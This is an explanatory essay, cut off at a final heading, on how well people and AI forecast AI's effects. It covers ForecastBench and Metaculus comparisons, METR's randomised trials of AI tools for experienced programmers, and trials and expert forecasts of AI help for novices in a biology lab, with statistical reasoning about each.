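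### Likely parity on ForecastBench

Forecasting elections, prices and conflicts depends less on technical knowledge than forecasting research results does, and superforecasters have long set the standard for accuracy. ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated from templates using sources such as stock prices and conflict records. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events.

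In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

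The institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A somewhat worse system could also get a high p-value if the scores are noisy, so these results don't prove equality. The institute therefore calls parity likely and does not claim that AI has pulled ahead.

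The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the AI systems are answering new ones. The institute therefore has to adjust for how hard each set is. In an invented example, superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.08 on the old questions and an older model scores 0.12. On the new questions, a new system scores 0.10 and the same older model scores 0.14. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the older model by 0.04, so they look equally good.

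This adjustment works only if the older model still forecasts as well as it used to. If its score rose to 0.14 only because its knowledge is out of date, the new questions are no harder, and the new system is really worse than the superforecasters. A larger set of reference forecasters makes the adjustment more reliable, as long as they aren't all systems with ageing knowledge.

### Objections from Good Judgment

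Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised several objections before the July results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* responds to a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Many of the superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little, because the 2024 baseline was frozen and many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but these objections are reasonable.

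The institute partly agrees. It accepts that dataset questions suit language models, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions. It also warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles.

Another complaint is that AI developers get many attempts. If each of 20 slightly inferior systems had an independent 10% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck, the chance that at least one would beat them is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The real chance is lower because the systems answer overlapping questions and often use the same underlying models. For the same reason, 17 entries above the superforecasters are much weaker evidence than 17 independent wins.

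Good Judgment adds that the benchmark leaves out teamwork, advanced ways of combining forecasts, and the updating of forecasts. Teamwork and updating accounted for much of superforecasters' accuracy in the original tournaments. ForecastBench therefore can't show whether AI matches a superforecaster team at its best, and the changes announced in July don't include a test of this.

Another weakness of market questions is that a system with web access can look up the current market price and submit something close to it. If ForecastBench still scores open questions against the crowd's latest forecast, the system would score well even before the question resolved. People can copy prices too, so copying doesn't necessarily favour AI, but it makes the two sides look more alike. It would be better to measure how much each side improves on the market price at the time of the forecast.

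### Professional forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions over the same period. Its team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In the last one, the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

The gap appears to have shrunk since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the professionals. The estimate extends the trend for standard models and adds nine months of progress to account for "scaffolds", programs that guide a model through research and forecasting. At the current rate of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in about six months. But the nine-month figure was old, and some people in the field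 thought it was too low.

An AI system from the company Preseen came third, behind two people, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions. Partway through the summer cup, the same system was in about 40th place, so one season's ranking is weak evidence of who forecasts best. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. Preseen's system had already won a separate contest about finance, where AI probably benefits from plentiful data.

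Preseen also told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. An AI can make a lot of money without being more accurate than the best people, because it can check hundreds of markets a week and bet on the few with bad prices. We also hear less from companies whose bots lost money.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how predictable these events are and people are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI accuracy should level off soon after it matches that of trained people. If AI systems instead keep improving on the same kinds of questions, people must have been missing predictable patterns.

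### People forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasters can also use AI for help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. They instructed one group's assistant to follow superforecasters' methods and a second group's to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model that did not give numerical forecasts.

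Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Without one question that had an unusually large influence on this result, the improvement was 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the deliberately bad one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that good instructions matter.

Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped. People may have ignored its worst advice and used its facts, or any numerical starting point may have helped them avoid wild guesses. The trial can't distinguish these explanations. Its participants were not specialists forecasting their own field, and such specialists may gain less from an assistant's general knowledge.

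### Shared advice and shared errors

If many experts consult similar AI systems, each may become more accurate while their errors become more alike. This matters because averaging helps less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ forecasters have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and no overall bias. The expected squared error of their mean forecast is

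$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If ten experts have $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, their mean forecast has an expected squared error of 0.28. If an assistant reduces each expert's squared error by 25% but raises the correlation to 0.5, the error of the mean forecast rises to $0.75\times 0.55$, or about 0.41, even though each expert has improved. With the same individual improvement, the group benefits only if the correlation stays below about 0.3.

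Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that AI assistance made the combined forecast worse by making individual forecasts less diverse. But the trial had only six questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people may rely more on assistants as the assistants improve.

In the BrainBench study, Luo and colleagues found that different language models tended to struggle with the same items, with an average correlation of 0.75. The correlation between models and neuroscientists was only 0.15, though random variation in people's answers probably makes this figure too low. These results are indirect evidence that giving each expert a different language model might do little to prevent them from making the same errors.

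Agreement between AI systems is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their answers were 7% and 8.8%, but both may have relied on the same articles and made the same mistake.

The low correlation between models and neuroscientists also suggests that combining their forecasts could work well, since each may catch errors the other misses. To keep this benefit, an organisation can ask experts to record a forecast before they consult the AI, then combine these first forecasts with the AI's. It can also record the experts' forecasts after they see the AI's answer and, once enough questions have resolved, check which version was more accurate.

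## Predicting what AI tools do for experienced programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save experienced programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers also collected forecasts from the participants and outside experts, and the average forecast in every group was in the wrong direction.

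### How the trial worked

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. Only then did METR flip a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. (METR assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, but leaving them out barely changes the result.)

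On tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished contributions. A programmer with an AI tool can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. METR avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

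Some tasks are much bigger than others, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty. If $T$ is the time a task took and $\hat{T}$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, their model is

$$\log T=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{AI}+\delta\log\hat{T}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathrm{AI}$ is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The estimated percentage change in time, $e^{\beta}-1$, was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

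### The forecasts on one scale

The table shows what each group's average answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the coin flip | 76 |
| 34 economics experts | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers, after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The outside experts gave their forecasts partway through the trial, before METR knew the result. The machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies, but they did no better than the economists, and both groups were further off than the developers.

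The published evidence may have misled the experts. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers with the tool finished a task in 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial inside one company in which developers with AI were about 21% faster. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% less time fall between these results. But both trials used artificial tasks, while METR's developers did real work on code they knew well. METR had told the experts this, so they could have adjusted their forecasts.

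### A payment rule that was not proper

METR paid the experts for accuracy. They predicted the ratio $S$ of the average time without AI to the average time with it, so $S=2$ would mean that AI halved the time. An expert who guessed $g$ received, in dollars,

$$\max\left(0,\ 50\times\left(1-(S-g)^2\right)\right).$$

About a third of them could earn up to $100 instead of $50. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this payment rule isn't proper, meaning that an honest guess doesn't always have the highest expected payment. This is because payments can't fall below zero, so once a guess is off by more than 1, a bigger error doesn't reduce the payment further.

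Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that $S$ is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3. Her average is 1.8, which she should report if METR charged her for squared error without a floor. With the floor, reporting 1.8 earns her $10.80 on average and reporting 1 earns her $30, so she does best by ignoring the less likely outcome. The floor matters only to experts who think they could be off by more than 1, so it probably distorted few answers.

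Converting the experts' ratios into minutes causes another small distortion, which Becker and colleagues also mention. An expert who thinks $S$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 should answer 1.5, which converts to 67 minutes. But the time she expects is the average of 100 and 50 minutes, or 75. The table may therefore make the experts look somewhat more optimistic than they were, though the distortion is far too small to explain a gap of almost 60 minutes.

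### What the developers predicted well

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Their forecasts helped make the estimate of AI's effect more precise, and that estimate showed that they had been wrong about the effect.

A correlation shows only whether longer forecasts go with longer tasks. If a developer's forecasts for AI tasks are each a third too low, the correlation stays the same. The online workers in DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment were similarly better at ranking results than at predicting their overall level.

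The developers could also tell, to some extent, where AI would help more. The slowdown was steadily smaller on tasks where they had forecast larger time savings, and it disappeared where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. They might have lost little or no time if they had used AI only where they expected it to help most. This evidence is tentative because dividing 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each.

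### Why using the tool did not correct them

By the end of the trial, the developers had spent many hours working with AI, but their estimate had risen only from 76 minutes to 80. One reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

A developer could instead compare her average times on the two kinds of task, but she would have too few tasks to learn much. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found that, even after adjusting for the forecasts, times for individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.60 to 0.66 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.9. The average developer had between eight and nine tasks with AI and about seven without. If AI lengthened her work from 100 minutes to 119, a careful comparison of her own tasks could easily put the second figure anywhere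 from about 63 to 224 minutes. About three times in ten, she would seem to have saved time. Her own task times therefore gave her little reason to give up her earlier belief.

Working with AI may also feel faster because it feels easier. Some developers said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably valued something about it other than speed.

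Programmers' satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor measure of how much time it saves them. In a survey of 2,898 engineers described in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

### Five likely causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The five likely causes are:

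- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it on tasks where it cost them time.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had often done before.
- The projects were large and complex. Some developers complained that the AI made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks checking and cleaning up its output.
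- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

Overoptimism is unusual on this list because it makes the forecasting error a cause of the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so one who knew it would slow her down could have worked without it and taken about 100 minutes. But the main evidence for this cause is the mistaken forecasts, which don't show how much time the optimism added. Becker and colleagues also warn that they have too little data to test the causes separately.

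They consider several explanations unlikely, including outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. They found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was prohibited.

### How firm the 19% is

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the true slowdown could be close to zero. METR considers "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The confidence interval supports this, since its lower end corresponds to 102 minutes, barely a slowdown but still far above the developers' estimates of 76 and 80 minutes.

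Another concern is that the developers reported their own times. Where METR could check these times against the length of the screen recordings, it found a slowdown of 24% using the reported times and 25% using the recordings.

The developers may also have lacked practice with Cursor. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it worked about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support this explanation. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the estimated benefit for experienced users to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to settle the question.

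Lijo reproduced METR's estimate exactly but showed that the size of the slowdown depends on how one summarises the data:

| Summary | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Typical ratio of times, adjusted for difficulty (METR's choice) | +19% |
| Total hours, adjusted for difficulty | +24% |
| Total hours, unadjusted | +34% |

To see why the first two figures differ, suppose two tasks would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes half as long (50 minutes) and the other twice as long (200 minutes). The typical (geometric mean) ratio shows no change, but the total rises from 200 minutes to 250, or 25%. Times in METR's data also varied more with AI, which raises the total. The unadjusted figure is higher still because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat bigger. METR had also reported the 34%.

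The choice of summary statistic also affects how wrong the forecasts look. METR asked the experts to forecast a ratio of average times and calculated the developers' 24% forecast the same way. The comparable result is therefore Lijo's +24%, or 124 minutes, so the usual comparison with 119 minutes slightly understates the forecasters' errors.

Lijo also used a method designed for small samples, which gave an interval for METR's own summary of −0.2% to +41.6%, just including zero. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, he calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% or as many as 82% of the tasks. Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared the preprint with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, so the arguments need checking, but the data and code are public.

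### When programmers underestimated the tool

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares METR's trial with the Copilot trial, in which people apparently made the opposite mistake. For the Copilot trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and paid them more for finishing sooner. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, which is equivalent to 44 minutes with Copilot for every 100 without it.

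Afterwards the programmers estimated on average that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%. By that estimate, a 100-minute task would take 65 minutes if they meant 35% less time, or 74 minutes if they meant 35% more work per hour. Both figures are well above 44 minutes.

The people without Copilot, who watched a one-minute demonstration video, also gave an average estimate of 35%. People apparently learned no more about the tool's effect from using it for about an hour than from watching the video. Similarly, the developers' estimate in METR's trial barely changed after they used the tools. People in both trials believed the benefit was moderate, although the measured effect was a large saving in the Copilot trial and a loss in METR's.

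The evidence that people underestimated Copilot is weaker than the evidence that METR's developers overestimated their tools. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the true figure could be 35%. Peng and colleagues also worked mostly for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review, notes that the effect has been smaller in every later study that extended the work to a broader population.

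Lobentanzer attributes the different outcomes to the complexity of the tasks. A simple web server is a small, self-contained job that probably appears many times in AI models' training data, while a change to an old codebase of a million lines requires much more context. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the pay and the people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. The freelancers, for example, had six years of experience on average and were starting on unfamiliar code.

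Lobentanzer concludes that expectations systematically exceed the benefits, even though the Copilot trial is an exception. Evidence from medicine supports the more modest claim that people are poor judges of the time they save. In one study he cites, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought an AI note-taking tool had reduced the time they spent on documentation, but they were no more likely to have had a reduction than the physicians who didn't perceive one.

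### The 2025–2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

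Both new estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

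For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 40 minutes each, saving her 24% of her time overall. If she keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 15%. If she keeps out all four, it falls to zero.

Developers in the first trial could tell to some extent where AI would help most, so the missing tasks probably included many of the best ones for AI. METR therefore thinks the estimates likely understate the benefit. But developers left those tasks out because they believed the benefit was large, and the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about the size of the effect.

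Newer tools also make time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and could not easily say how long each task had taken them. METR plans to try other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and fixed tasks that developers don't choose.

### What programmers report now

AI models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown measured then doesn't show how current tools affect developers. METR believes AI probably sped up experienced open-source developers by early 2026, but its trial provides only very weak evidence about how much. The original result did not apply to beginners or to people writing new programs from scratch, who may have benefited even in 2025.

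Self-reports suggest a much larger effect than METR's second trial does. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey covered 349 technical workers, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, as METR had expected. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

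The respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The developers in that trial believed AI had given them a similar gain in speed, since finishing in 80 minutes instead of 100 means working 1.25 times as fast. The survey answer relies on the same kind of judgement that failed in the trial, though it may still be right, because it concerns value rather than speed and came from different people.

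The gap between self-reports and measurements appears across the research on AI coding assistants. A systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), finds that positive results are the most common overall, but that neutral and negative ones are much more common in studies that use objective measures. Survey wording may contribute. If a question asks whether people agree that AI makes them faster, both the people AI slows down and those who notice no difference can only disagree.

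The survey respondents forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR could repeat the question then, but the answers would show only whether people's beliefs had changed as they expected. Scoring the forecast properly would require a measured comparison.

The smaller the claimed effect, the harder that comparison would be. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks if times varied as much as they did in METR's first trial. Detecting a threefold speed-up would take far fewer. If a developer flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each of about 15 tasks, she would usually estimate that work taking 100 minutes without AI took between 18 and 63 minutes with it, which she could hardly mistake for no effect. But she would have to do about half the tasks without AI, and work on one at a time so that she could measure how long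 each took.

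## Predicting what AI does for novices in a biology laboratory

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among other things, it asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. The respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025.

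The experts knew their subject well; 78% had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. But the question was about progress in AI rather than virology. The superforecasters made the same mistake as the experts.

Respondents probably misjudged AI's existing ability as well as its future progress. TIME reports that they didn't know SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, was already trying it on AI systems. Without a current AI score, they had to guess how good AI already was and how quickly it was improving.

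The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged only 22% on the parts they took. An AI system that does better is clearly capable, but people who worry about AI-assisted biological weapons also need to know whether a beginner with an AI assistant could carry out the work in a real laboratory, which the score doesn't show.

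### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

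The participants received safety training and a general introduction to language models, but otherwise had to teach themselves. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with it (5.2%).

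With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

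The intermediate results look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead at the later steps, so these 21 results aren't independent evidence.

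After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates Active Site assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

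| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The overall forecast of 12% success without AI may have been about right, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. The virologists' forecast of 30% was clearly too high, and Active Site's own forecast of 18.8% probably was too. For the group with AI, the data are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, which rules out the overall forecast of 27%.

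The trial shows much more clearly that forecasters expected too many people with AI to succeed than that they overestimated the effect of AI. Their overall medians imply that AI would make success 2.3 times as likely, which is just inside the trial's interval.

The differences between groups of forecasters are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.18 for the forecasts without AI and 0.065 for those with it. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.73 and 0.24. None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme forecasts can distort, so the researchers also repeatedly drew new random samples of their forecasters and compared the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median,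 followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, but up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one.

The list of the most accurate forecasters is stronger evidence against the virologists. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance of a top 15 without virologists. But the researchers tried several cut-offs before settling on the top 15, and all the forecasts concerned the same trial, so anyone who was generally pessimistic about novices would have done well.

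### Experts misjudging beginners

The virologists did badly mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. Their forecast for the group with AI was 7.7 times the actual rate, and this error has two parts:

$$\frac{40}{5.2}\approx\frac{30}{6.6}\times\frac{1.33}{0.79}\approx 4.5\times 1.7.$$

The virologists were off by a factor of 4.5 about novices without AI and by a factor of 1.7 about what AI would add. Superforecasters were off by factors of 1.2 and 2.5, so they were nearly right about the novices but expected too much from AI. This division is rough, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any one forecaster believed. The 0.79 is also very uncertain. Using a model, the researchers estimated AI's effect on completing all three core tasks at 1.32, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply.

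An expert who has done a procedure hundreds of times no longer notices many of the decisions it involves. The beginners whom virologists see at work are usually students who have chosen the field and can ask a colleague when something goes wrong. Active Site's novices had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and nobody could tell them why an attempt had failed. Virologists rarely see how people do under those conditions, so their experience gives them little basis for a forecast. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Hong and colleagues report that the procedures were considerably harder for novices than the experts they consulted and a pilot test had suggested.

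Forecasters can easily be too optimistic when they forecast three tasks together. Someone who expects 30% of novices to complete all three must expect at least 30% to complete the hardest one. Only 12% of the novices without AI produced the virus. A forecaster who first estimated each task separately might have noticed that 30% was too high.

Multiplying the separate estimates would have produced the opposite error. Without AI, the success rates on the three tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%, which multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of people completed all three. People who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others, and participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus.

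Experts also sometimes overestimate how hard laboratory work is for beginners. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Although the experts knew the work, they predicted poorly both which parts beginners would find hard and how many would finish.

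Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, novices with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The programmers in METR's trial had barely changed their minds, perhaps because finishing a task gave them less clear feedback than the novices got when their cells died.

### Stating updates in advance

Both surveys also asked how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how various findings would change that estimate. In the 2025 study on the virology test, the median expert put the annual risk of an outbreak killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the top team of virologists by early 2026.

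A consistent forecaster's overall probability is an average of her conditional ones:

$$P(\text{outbreak})=P(\text{match})\,P(\text{outbreak}\mid\text{match})+P(\text{no match})\,P(\text{outbreak}\mid\text{no match}).$$

An expert who estimates 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the team can't consider a match more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Most respondents didn't expect a match until after 2030, so the two medians are consistent. But AI did match the team, so an expert who still believed both numbers should have raised her overall estimate to 1.5%, unless she had also learned something reassuring.

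The later survey gives a reason to doubt that people update this much. Its respondents forecast the laboratory trial months after o3's result became public, and their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. But they were a different group and may never have thought the virology test was so important, so their answers can't show whether the original experts raised their estimates as they had said they would. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again to find out.

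Three months after the first survey, the institute went back to the same 77 forecasters, and 65 of them learned the results of the laboratory trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The trial may not have caused all of this change. The respondents also saw one another's forecasts, which could have pulled them towards the group's view. They also had three more months of news about AI, so some who raised their estimates may have been reacting to newer models.

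Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of repeating the trial with 2026 models would affect the estimates. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Respondents therefore thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk. This is plausible because someone who wants to cause an outbreak faces other obstacles besides laboratory technique.

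Knowing how each possible result would change forecasters' estimates is useful before anyone runs a trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped to run it. If no possible result would change anyone's estimate of the risk, a funder who mainly cares about that risk should spend the money elsewhere. Stating updates in advance also makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later. A forecaster who wrote down that a 25% success rate would double her estimate can still change her mind, but she has to explain why her earlier answer was wrong.

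Even a carefully stated update may be mistaken. An expert who imagined AI matching virologists on a test probably also imagined that it could help people in the laboratory, but until the Active Site trial she had little evidence about how closely test performance is related to usefulness in the laboratory.

### The same models on a screen

AI helped novices much more when they worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on questions from eight biology benchmarks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

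Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy. The share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%.

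AI alone often did better than novices using it. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test without a person. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. On a long virology design task, AI didn't help the novices, perhaps because the researchers had already given them the most important paper.

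The study was small. Ten participants answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 mostly did one programming task each. The average effect is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten people are too few to show how much the effect varies between novices.

Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain why AI helped novices so much more on a screen than in the laboratory. A novice working on a screen can copy the model's answer and submit it, but in the laboratory she has to recognise whether the answer is right and then carry it out by hand. Joe Torres, who helped lead the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups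 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A forecaster who applied the on-screen result to the laboratory would have made much the same mistake as the people in the survey. Multiplying the laboratory success rate without AI, 6.6%, by the on-screen study's factor of 3.4 gives about 22%, far above the actual 5.2% with AI. The on-screen study compared people with and without AI, but it measured how well they answered test questions.

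### Opposite errors about tests and people

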